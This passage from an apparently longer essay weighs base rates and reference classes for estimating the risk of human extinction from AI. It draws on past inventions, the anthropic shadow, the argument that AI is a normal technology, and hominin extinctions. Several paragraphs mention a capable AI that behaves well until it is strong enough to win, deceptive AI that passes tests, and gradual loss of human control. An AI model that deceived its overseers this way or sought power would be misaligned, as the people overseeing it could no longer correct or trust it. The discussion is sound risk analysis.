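The author also thinks the analogy is out of date. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, which may be a sensible basis for guessing how many the next war will kill. But it would be absurd to estimate the deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine this way, because there is direct evidence about that war. In 2005, broad comparisons such as the one with evolution may have been among the best guides to AI available. Now there are AI systems to examine, and even poor evidence about them is better than the analogy.

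Unlike Pope, however, the author accepts a "weak form" of the analogy, in which a process that keeps whatever meets some criterion can produce something whose goals are not to meet that criterion as well as possible. The author agrees that human evolution seems to show this can happen, but thinks this is about as strong a conclusion as evolution supports. A commenter replied that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution. When a complicated system scores well in training, the score doesn't reveal how the system achieves it, so one can't safely predict what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. The commenter considers human evolution one piece of evidence for that argument, and perhaps the central example.

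## The optimists' case: past technologies did not end the world

People have taken up new technologies for thousands of years, and humanity has survived all of them. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the writer Richard Hanania adds that he finds it hard to think of many technologies that people used voluntarily and that failed to make the world better off in the long run. Hanania argues from this historical record, unlike the economist Tyler Cowen, who reasons from how little anyone can foresee about AI.

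He came to it by way of a different argument. Hanania's essay lists eight reasons why AI might not kill everyone, among them that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that AIs will keep one another in check, and that research will stagnate. He gives each reason a probability between 10% and 35%, and admits that he made the numbers up. If the eight are independent, the chance that all of them are false is

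0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 12%.

Hanania takes this as a rough probability that AI ends humanity, and expects further reasons would lower it. He also gives a 40% chance that nobody could prevent the catastrophe and a 40% chance that politics would block a solution, which leaves about a 4% chance of a catastrophe that people could prevent.

The result depends heavily on the reasons being independent. If they overlapped as much as possible, so that the less likely ones were true only when the most likely one was, the chance that all eight fail would be 65%. Hanania concedes that some of them overlap, but thinks there are more ways to split the reasons further than to merge them.

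A commenter used the same method to argue the opposite, saying that AI could kill everyone in many ways and only one of them has to happen. Hanania replied that no technology in recorded history had killed everyone or even come close, and that nearly all had been good. When two arguments seem equally plausible, he prefers the one that would have been correct at every point in the past. This reply is powerful because it doesn't require anybody to know how AI works. An ingenious person could have invented a disaster for each new machine, and people who ignored those stories would have been right every time.

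### Why forecasters start from base rates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a spectrum of cases in which past frequencies become steadily less reliable as a guide to the future. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. For car accidents, an insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash from how often similar drivers have crashed, starting with everyone in the same city and then narrowing the group by age or type of car. Two reasonable sets of past data might give estimates that differ by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer.

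In geopolitics, the choice of reference class is much less clear. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the eurozone in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still count an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Tetlock thinks base rates are useful even for events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

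Forecasters who start from a base rate are less likely to be swayed by persuasive detail, such as the outline and chapters that misled Kahneman's curriculum team. A story about how AI takes over can mislead in the same way, because one chain of events is easier to picture than the many points at which it could break.

The forecaster then adjusts the base rate for whatever makes the new case different. An optimist who cites past technologies can therefore accept that the pessimist's reasons count for something and ask whether they are strong enough to outweigh the record.

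### A hundred inventions and no extinctions

Alexander uses a round figure of a hundred major inventions, and since none of them ended the world, the base rate is zero. Some optimists conclude that any forecast of extinction should start from zero. But that rate doesn't reflect the number of cases behind it. People would trust a bridge that a hundred lorries have crossed safely more than a bridge that only one has, even though both have a failure rate of zero.

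The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule that distinguishes them. Suppose that every invention has the same unknown chance *p* of killing everyone, and that before looking at the record we think every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of *n* harmless inventions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which becomes tiny when *p* is large, so a long harmless record makes large values of *p* hard to believe. Averaging over the values of *p*, each weighted by how well it fits the record, gives the probability that the next invention kills everyone:

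1/(*n* + 2).

Adding two imaginary cases to the record, one fatal and one harmless, gives the same answer. Many statisticians prefer to start from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which puts more weight on values of *p* close to 0 or 1. This amounts to adding half a fatal case and half a harmless one, so the estimate becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1).

One can also use the record to set an upper bound on *p*. If *p* were higher than the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5%, a record with no disasters would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

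| Harmless cases (*n*) | Laplace's rule | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 95% upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | about 0.5% | about 3% |
| 10 | about 8% | about 4.5% | about 26% |

(For ten cases, the shortcut 3/*n* would give 30%, which is too rough, so the table has the exact figure.)

A hundred inventions that did not end the world are strong evidence against a large risk. If each had carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving them all. But at 1% each, the chance would have been 37%, and at one in a million each, nearly 100%. The last two figures differ by less than a factor of three, so the record barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from a negligible one.

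We could not settle the matter by finding the forecaster with the best track record either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports that probability, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. The first is the better forecaster, but even under a scoring rule that severely penalizes confident mistakes, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the first having the better score.

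For small risks, then, the estimate depends mostly on what one believed beforehand. Both formulas assume that the first invention had a 50% chance of killing everyone, which is far too high for something like a plough. An optimist might start from 1% instead, by adding 0.01 of a fatal case and 0.99 of a harmless one. After a hundred harmless inventions, her estimate would be 0.01/101, or about 1 in 10,000, which is about a hundred times lower than Laplace's estimate from the same record. She may well be right, but she needs a reason for starting at 1% that doesn't come from that record.

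Small risks also accumulate. Under Laplace's rule, after *n* harmless inventions, the chance that the next *m* are all harmless is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the first hundred were harmless, the chance that the next hundred will be too is 101/201, or about one half. Someone who accepts Laplace's 1% risk of extinction from the next invention must therefore also accept about even odds of extinction within the next hundred.

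### Which inventions count

Most of the hundred inventions couldn't have killed everyone. That the loom proved safe is no reason to think a nuclear bomb is. Suppose that only ten of the hundred ever looked capable of killing everyone. Counting only those ten would raise Laplace's estimate from 1% to 8% and the other from 0.5% to 4.5%, even though the historical facts are the same.

This greatly affects how much evidence a pessimist needs. To move someone from Laplace's estimate for a hundred cases to a probability of 50%, the pessimist needs evidence that is 101 times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. Starting from ten cases, the evidence needs to be only 11 times as likely.

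There is no agreed list of ten. Nuclear weapons would surely be on it, but "looked capable" also covers some machines that were probably never dangerous. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven began its experiments, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, and physicists wrote a detailed report on the danger. If one counted every notable machine or chemical and reached a thousand cases, Laplace's estimate would fall to about 0.1%. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, gets starting probabilities for AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes one chooses and how one combines them.

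Laplace's rule also assumes that *p* is the same for every invention, which is doubtful if technology grows more powerful. *Extinction of the human species* points out that people could not have built nuclear bombs before the last century, and predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible. If so, the harmless early inventions are poor evidence about the later ones. But the paper also lists reasons why people are hard to exterminate. They live in a wide range of environments, so a catastrophe would have to reach nearly all of them, and they may learn about the threat and respond in time. An optimist can add that those defences have improved along with the weapons.

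### Who would record a failure?

When Hanania appealed to the record of past technologies, another commenter called this argument survivorship bias. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so the record would contain no extinctions whether or not inventions were dangerous.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for natural disasters. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose risks people estimate from how often they have happened. The paper argues that this method systematically underestimates the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. It uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of possible history that nobody could live to see.

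*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model. In a version with round numbers, each of 200 planets has a 50% chance of suffering some catastrophe. The catastrophe strikes 100 of them. Intelligent life later appears on only ten of those, but on all 100 of the planets that escaped. Of the 110 planets with intelligent life, only ten have the catastrophe in their history, so observers would estimate the risk at about 9% when it was really 50%. If the catastrophe always prevented intelligent life, no observers would find a trace of it, however common it was.

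One response is to look for evidence that isn't biased by our own survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom do this in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They agree that the Earth's long survival can't by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare, because all observers live on planets that have survived so far. But if such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before such an event had time to occur. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they conclude from the rate at which planets form that a habitable planet suffers such an event at most about once in a billion years. This bound applies to cosmic events unrelated to human activity.

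In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use humanity's survival so far to put an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes, known or unknown. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance had been 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true chance is almost certainly lower. They think it is likely below 1 in 87,000, or below 1 in 870,000 based on the longer record of the genus *Homo*. They also think survivorship bias is unlikely to affect these bounds, which are consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, the typical lifespans of hominin species and the frequency of mass extinctions.

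The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes some of the larger claims for the anthropic shadow in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. An analogy with surgery suggests that survival can be evidence of low risk. A patient who wakes up after ten operations by the same surgeon has good evidence that the surgeon is competent, even though she could never have woken to find that she had died, because a bad surgeon would probably have killed her by now. We can learn nothing from a record without extinctions if we assume from the start that somebody is here to look back, since that assumption makes the record certain. But our survival is evidence that the risks were low if we treat it as something that might not have happened.

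None of this work measures the danger of technology. Our species has survived natural hazards for 200,000 years, but nuclear weapons for only about 80. By the same arithmetic, 80 years without extinction rule out little more than a yearly risk above 4%. The anthropic shadow is at most a reason to trust the count less, and it isn't evidence that inventions are dangerous.

Optimists have a better answer than disputing the point about observers. They can reply that survivorship hides only the disasters that killed everyone. An invention that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of witnesses, or millions if it had come early in history. If inventions often had the power to kill everybody, we should expect to find some that killed a tenth or a half. Hanania's remark that none had "even really come close" therefore supports his argument more than the bare fact of survival does. Near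 misses can remain visible for a very long time. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* mentions a speculative hypothesis that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago reduced the human population to about a thousand.

Technologies have caused partial disasters. Commenters on Hanania's essay named cigarettes, asbestos, leaded petrol and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer. These are good counterexamples to the idea that technologies people choose always do good, but none came close to ending humanity.

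How much we can learn from the near misses depends on whether small disasters and total ones have the same causes, as they do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often much larger ones should occur, because they can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Nobody has such a model for technology, and some technological dangers may have no small version. If a collider could have made a black hole that swallowed the Earth, there would have been no smaller accident to learn from. Many pessimists expect an AI takeover to be similar, because they think a capable AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win.

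### Coffee and other false alarms

Optimists also cite a record of warnings, which is easy to confuse with the record of inventions. Most of the hundred inventions probably alarmed nobody, and many famous false alarms, such as those about overpopulation and global cooling, were not about a particular invention.

Warnings that technology will end the world are also fairly recent. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), there were none in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, because industry had not yet changed most people's daily lives. When Benjamin Franklin saw the first hot air balloons, he realised that air power would transform war, but hoped this would persuade rulers to give up war. Fears of technological apocalypse began only in about the 1860s. A count of failed prophecies therefore covers roughly 160 years, not the whole period since agriculture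 began.

In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander discusses an argument from an online thread that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. The obvious reply is that people have also worried about things that did happen. Alexander reports that this reply always seems to surprise people who make such arguments, and he looks for an interpretation that would make sense of the argument.

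Optimists may be using a single groundless fear about a past technology as an existence proof. The example shows that such fears can be groundless, which refutes anyone who is completely certain that AI will be a disaster. But few people claim such certainty, and one case should barely change anyone else's estimate, just as hearing that someone once won the lottery gives other players little reason to expect to win.

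Second, the coffee example may be meant to remind the listener of a wider pattern of needless panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But most people also remember dangers that the world ignored for too long. Tobacco killed many people and leaded petrol poisoned children before anyone worried enough about them, and Alexander adds OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions in Europe before the First World War. Anyone using the pattern as evidence would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show, but also that requiring it would rule out at least 90% of ordinary argument.

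Coffee might instead be one modest piece of evidence among many. Alexander compares it to the claim that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Tanks alone don't decide a war, but a listener might reasonably become slightly more confident that Russia will win. How much more confident depends on how the speaker found the example. Suppose armies can be compared in a hundred ways. If the speaker came across the tanks by chance, they are weak evidence that Russia is ahead in general. If he was searching for anything in Russia's favour, they show only that Russia leads in at least one way, which the listener would have expected anyway.

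False alarms can also be cherry-picked. Even if 95 out of a hundred past warnings had been correct, someone looking for false ones would still find five. The tally of inventions is less open to this objection because it is supposed to include all the major ones, so a critic can look for omissions. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* also makes a claim about every case. It cites John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1930, for the point that fears of automation destroying jobs had always proved wrong. A critic could check that too, though it concerns unemployment, not extinction.

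Alexander admits that he had admired an argument of the same form on the other side. Stuart Russell tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had thought this a good warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But a hostile listener could reduce it to the claim that one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligence is too. People have also called things impossible and been right, as with perpetual motion. Rutherford's mistake shows that an expert can be overconfident, and the fear of coffee shows that an alarm can be needless. Both are existence proofs, so optimists too sometimes rely on single cases that don't show how often such errors occur.

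The coffee example may not be a false alarm. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people who organised in them contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. Technologies can also cause harm that nobody warned about. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the spread of AI companions, and some of the damage done by chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers.

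### AI as normal technology

The most developed version of the comparison with past technologies is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their argument doesn't depend on counting past cases. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades, through the same slow process as earlier technologies. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

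They divide that process into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Fast progress at the first stage does not necessarily speed up the last. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners who only installed electric motors gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

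Progress is even slower where mistakes can do serious damage. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because they could not practise freely on public roads.

This slowness is a reason for optimism because it gives people time to find and correct faults. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies are not naturally careful. Steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and early aviation companies all competed at the expense of safety until regulators made them bear the costs. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and military technologies are the most likely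 to appear on anybody's list of ten.

They expect the same process to catch an AI with the wrong goals. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an earlier stage, when somebody sends such a system to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone gave it control of something important. A deceptive AI might pass these tests, as pessimists fear. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage of being able to examine the inside of the system and use other AIs to help.

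The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster change, disputes six parts of this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Early evidence on this is mixed. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% who took up personal computers within three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that many people who have tried generative AI use it only a little.

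It is harder to know whether what slowed earlier technologies will also slow AI. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, so people had to do it. If AI can do much of the redesign itself, that cause of delay will weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that drug trials would still take time, organisations would still rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and societies would still not permit unlimited experiments on people. Their argument depends on whether these limits hold, so adding more harmless inventions to a few well-understood cases such as electricity would not strengthen it.

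Slow change may also be dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but objects that this is the wrong question. AI might still change what it means to be human more than any other technology has. People could also lose control to AI over several decades, and the loss would still be permanent.

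Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on how much AI may change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they say expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. They still think the pace of AI's impact will depend on how fast people and organisations change. But they want institutions to reform and society to become better at withstanding shocks, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, people survived past technologies partly through their own efforts, and they will have to make such efforts again with AI.

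Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, but they refuse to offer a base rate for extinction. They say that extinction by AI belongs to no useful reference class, and they reject the industrial revolution, animal extinctions and deadly accidents because none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They do not trust forecasters' judgement either. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3% and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%, and hardly anyone changed their mind after hearing the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore describe what they think will probably happen without giving a probability for the alternative.

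Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. In the formula *P* = (1 − *q*)*r*, a speculative risk is one for which *q*, the credence that the outcome is impossible, is well above zero. A pessimist who could show that catastrophic misalignment can happen would therefore be addressing a question that Narayanan and Kapoor consider open.

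## Which past cases AI belongs with

Pessimists also forecast from the frequency of past cases, as the optimist does with inventions. In *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum user called kpurens starts with a possibility proof. Eighteenth-century scholars disagreed about whether a species could die out, until the anatomist Georges Cuvier used mammoth fossils to show that one had. The post soon turns to the historical record, in which humans have caused extinctions on every continent they have settled, usually soon after arriving, and the large mammals that competed with them seem to have suffered most. A commenter adds that perhaps a dozen upright, highly social, human-like species have lived over the last several million years and that only ours is left. If AI comes to compete with us, the commenter says, "odds are" that we will die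 out too.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the hundred inventions give a base rate of about 0%, and the dozen successor species give one of about 100%. Alexander relies on neither, and in the same essay he estimates a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction. But the count of species deserves as much scrutiny as the list of inventions, because other people use it as a serious argument.

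### Did each human species wipe out the one before it?

The count treats every older species as the victim of the next. But a species can also disappear by gradually evolving into another. Similarly, Latin has no native speakers today, but nobody exterminated the people who spoke it. Their descendants came to speak Italian, French and Spanish.

Something similar may have happened to *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species. *Climate effects on archaic human habitats and species successions* compares the climates that suited different human species to find places where one may have given rise to another. The habitats of *heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals overlapped most in Europe, where researchers already thought the Neanderthals originated. If the Neanderthals descended from a *heidelbergensis* population there, that population did not die out in the way pessimists fear we will.

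Alexander's own example of *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* has a different problem. *Erectus* may eventually have driven *habilis* extinct, but the two species coexisted for a long time first. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) uses published fossil dates that put *habilis* at 2.35 to 1.65 million years ago and the first *erectus* at 1.81 million years ago, an overlap of about 160,000 years. Fossils rarely preserve the first or last members of a species. When van Holstein and Foley correct for this, the overlap grows to about 0.9 or 1.3 million years, depending on the method, which is several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

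Van Holstein and Foley also looked for signs of competition in the fossil record as a whole. If hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) had driven one another extinct through competition, extinctions should have been more frequent when more species were alive. They found no such correlation across hominins, which fits the view that climate played a greater part in extinctions than in the origin of new species. Within the genus *Homo*, extinctions were *less* frequent when there were more species. They suggest that competition may have pushed *Homo* into new territory, where new ways of living let it survive. These patterns don't show what ended any particular species, and they mention that competition may have contributed to a burst of hominin extinctions about 1.5 million years ago.

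The Neanderthals are the pessimists' best case, but researchers still disagree about what happened to them. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the explanations into four groups, which can be true together:

- Neanderthal populations were too small and isolated to last.
- The climate changed, or new diseases arrived.
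- Modern humans outcompeted them.
- The two species interbred until one had absorbed the other.

Amadei and colleagues then model the last of these. In their model, small groups of modern humans from a much larger population repeatedly join Neanderthal bands and have children with them, and neither species has an advantage over the other. Over 10,000 to 30,000 years, this alone could replace almost all of the Neanderthals' genes. The model is itself a possibility proof, because it shows that interbreeding could have been enough if newcomers kept arriving, but not whether it was.

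Other evidence suggests that modern humans did play some part in the Neanderthals' extinction. According to *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia*, the area with a suitable climate was shrinking when the Neanderthals vanished, but they had survived two earlier periods, roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, when it was about as small. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* may have made the difference. The Neanderthals may also have been more vulnerable by then, since *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that the last of them were genetically very similar and mostly descended from a single population that spread out of south-western France about 65,000 years ago.

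A pessimist can use the Neanderthals' extinction as an analogy even if *Homo sapiens* weren't violent towards them. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* calls direct confrontation unsubstantiated, but says the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* links the Neanderthals' chances of survival to the supply of large plant-eating animals, which both species hunted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose low estimate of natural extinction risk is useful to optimists, think our lineage probably drove some other hominins extinct.

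A reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 collection of reference classes by Zach Freitas-Groff, suggested comparing us with other human species that met *Homo sapiens*, rather than with mammoths or lions, because AI is likely to compete with us for the same things. Freitas-Groff had already looked into this and thought *Homo sapiens* had probably not driven any other human species extinct, except possibly the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*, a species from the Indonesian island of Flores. He did not count absorption by interbreeding as extinction. Because the evidence about *floresiensis* was thin, he settled on perhaps one species out of about 18, or roughly 6%, and considered even that too uncertain to include.

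Part of the uncertainty is about which species belong in the denominator. *Homo habilis*, for instance, vanished long before *Homo sapiens* appeared, so we can't have caused its extinction, and it hardly counts as having survived us either. Van Holstein and Foley's dates include four other species that were still alive when ours appeared: the Neanderthals, *floresiensis*, *erectus* and *heidelbergensis*. If *Homo sapiens* caused only the Neanderthals' extinction, the rate is one in four. If every older species that has since died out counts, the rate is four in four, which restores the pessimists' 100%. Counting this way isn't absurd for someone worried about human extinction, but it ignores whether the newcomer was responsible.

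### Reference class tennis

In reference class tennis, one side cites the record of inventions and the other cites the record of successor species. Neither record settles the argument, because no rule determines which class AI belongs in and people can always propose another. Other proposals include slave rebellions and the first governments that raised a standing army and had to keep it from staging a coup. Alexander thinks choosing between base rates is as hard as thinking about AI in any other way. He points out that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, the fact that no starship has ever killed everyone would not reassure us.

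Yudkowsky uses "reference class tennis" more narrowly, for a misuse of reference classes. He criticised Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, for expecting a strong AI to resemble software that advises people, such as Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Yudkowsky argued that a strong AI would differ from Google Maps and the review site Yelp far more than those two differ from each other. Many programs also give no advice at all, so one could suspect that Karnofsky chose the class to fit the conclusion. A reader complained that nobody will admit to playing reference class tennis if the term only ever means bad reasoning.

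This is part of a wider dispute about the outside view. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that, applied with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" than the inside view. Yudkowsky objects that people use this finding to end conversations. Someone who has learned that past cases often predict better than intuition can dismiss any explanation of why this case is different, even if the explanation is correct, because every case seems different to the people involved in it.

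The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wants to drop the term "outside view". He likes reference classes and says he loves extrapolating trends, but he objects that the term has come to cover many methods, including a general distrust of ideas that sound weird. All of them gain prestige from Tetlock's research, he argues, though it tested only some of them. He also thinks people win approval just for saying that they have taken an outside view. He would rather they name the method they used, so that others can judge it.

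One reader defended the term with an example. Some people had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI was already at roughly insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in his book *Mind Children*. The reader concluded that "clever people who look at an AI and think of insects" is a useful reference class, and that its record should make us cautious about the new argument. Someone else replied that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip and that "insect-level" often just means "pretty dumb". Even here, they had to examine the individual cases to decide what the class showed.

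Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that a reference class should start a conversation. He also thinks people make too much of the tennis problem. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their base rates gives some idea of what is reasonable. If nothing else, we can find out which classes a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

Pessimists can also argue badly about which past cases AI belongs with. Some say that people who call a 95% chance of doom overconfident should say the same about a 5% chance, which amounts to being 95% sure of survival. They add that, among all the cases in which something more intelligent has emerged, a 95% chance of doom is the modest estimate. In 2025 an online writer known as leogao, who admitted having once argued this way, asked other pessimists to stop. Many listeners have heard about the end of the world mainly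 from cranks and swindlers. They put the pessimist in that class, and a clever argument for switching to another class makes them more suspicious. In leogao's view, it is better to give them the evidence directly.

A critic accepted this as advice about persuasion but not as an account of how people ought to reason. The critic argued that a claim isn't less likely to be true just because it would matter a great deal, unless there is reason to suspect that it has spread because it is gripping. The two sides are using very different reference classes, since one counts what happens when a more intelligent species appears and the other counts what happens after somebody predicts the apocalypse.

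### Counting several classes at once

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, is the most thorough attempt to collect reference classes instead of choosing one. He estimates how often past events comparable to the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) led to extinction, and what share of the available resources the newcomer took. He makes separate estimates for the first ten years, the first fifty, and the newcomer's whole lifetime. He gives a figure for extinction within fifty years for five of his six classes.

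| Reference class | What he estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past technologies | Chance that a threatening invention kills everyone | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of eight billion deaths | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
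| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The sixth class, governments and corporations, covers only resources. Freitas-Groff includes it because an organisation can do things that no individual can, and so may already be a kind of superhuman intelligence.

He readily admits that the classes are a strange collection. The products include cars, medicines and meat, and the worst figure is for car models, 58.5% of which were recalled within 50 years of production. The class of known threats ranges from asteroids to biological weapons. He expects it to give too low a figure for AI, because killing everyone is hard to do by accident and easier for something that is trying to do it. He finds the record of current AI systems almost useless for estimating the risk of extinction, since they have killed too few people for anyone to extrapolate to eight billion.

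For technologies, he counts only inventions that he could imagine causing something like extinction. His three ways of counting imply about 81 individual inventions, nine distinct categories, or about seven inventions if past technologies seemed threatening as often as emerging ones do now. None of them killed everyone, so with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) starting point, the estimates run from 0.61% to 6.33%. He thinks these are probably too high because the method starts from even odds.

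The estimates for species range from zero to 67%. The zero is for birds on islands where people introduced plant-eating mammals, and the 67% is the share of large-animal genera that died out soon after humans arrived. He also has to decide how quickly an AI would act. Early humans took many thousands of years to kill off the large animals, so if AI affects the world no faster than a new species does, fifty years is a very short time. But if what matters is the amount of computation, an AI might do as much in those fifty years as humans did in prehistory. He gives weight to both assumptions.

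Finally, he combines everything, giving the most weight to the species class, then to known threats, and much less to the rest. This gives his range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. He calls the exercise rough and encourages people to adjust the results, and his own final estimates are higher.

### How the average changes the order

The species that pessimists cite look more dangerous than the technologies that optimists cite when we compare the arithmetic means in the table, but the technologies look about five times as dangerous as the species when we compare the geometric means.

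The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. To get the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the appropriate root, so one very small estimate pulls the result down sharply. For example, 50% and 0.05% have an arithmetic mean of about 25% and a geometric mean of about 2%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next smallest estimate. His estimates for species vary enormously, while those for technologies vary by only a factor of ten, so the choice of average changes the species figure about thirteenfold and hardly changes the technology figure.

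Which average to use depends on what the estimates represent, not on facts about extinct species or AI. If you think one of the estimates is right and your weights are the probabilities that each is the right one, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the estimates are rough measurements of the same quantity, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Switching averages still reverses the order if you use the 8.24% and 0.907% in Freitas-Groff's longer section on species instead of the 6.69% and 0.524% in his summary.

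All four figures are also far from the 0% and 100% of Alexander's two counts.

### Taking over without killing anyone

Freitas-Groff's estimates for resources are much higher. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AGI would control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. Some of the evidence comes from comparing humans with other species, since people now use about half of the world's land. Some comes from organisations, since corporations hold about half of global assets and US government spending equals about 44% of the country's economy. The rest comes from how often major inventions have transformed society and from forecasts of how much work machines will do.

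These figures stand for how much of civilisation's future value will depend on what AI systems do, as Freitas-Groff explained in reply to a reader. They don't measure the probability that people lose control, because AI could be enormously important while people still decide what the systems do. He loosely guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future, a figure he chose because it lies between his estimates for extinction and for resources.

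Someone who accepted Freitas-Groff's starting points could therefore be fairly relaxed about extinction but quite worried about a permanent loss of control. The hundred inventions that optimists cite are less reassuring about control than about extinction, because people can survive an invention and still reorganise their whole lives around it.

### How much depends on the choice of class

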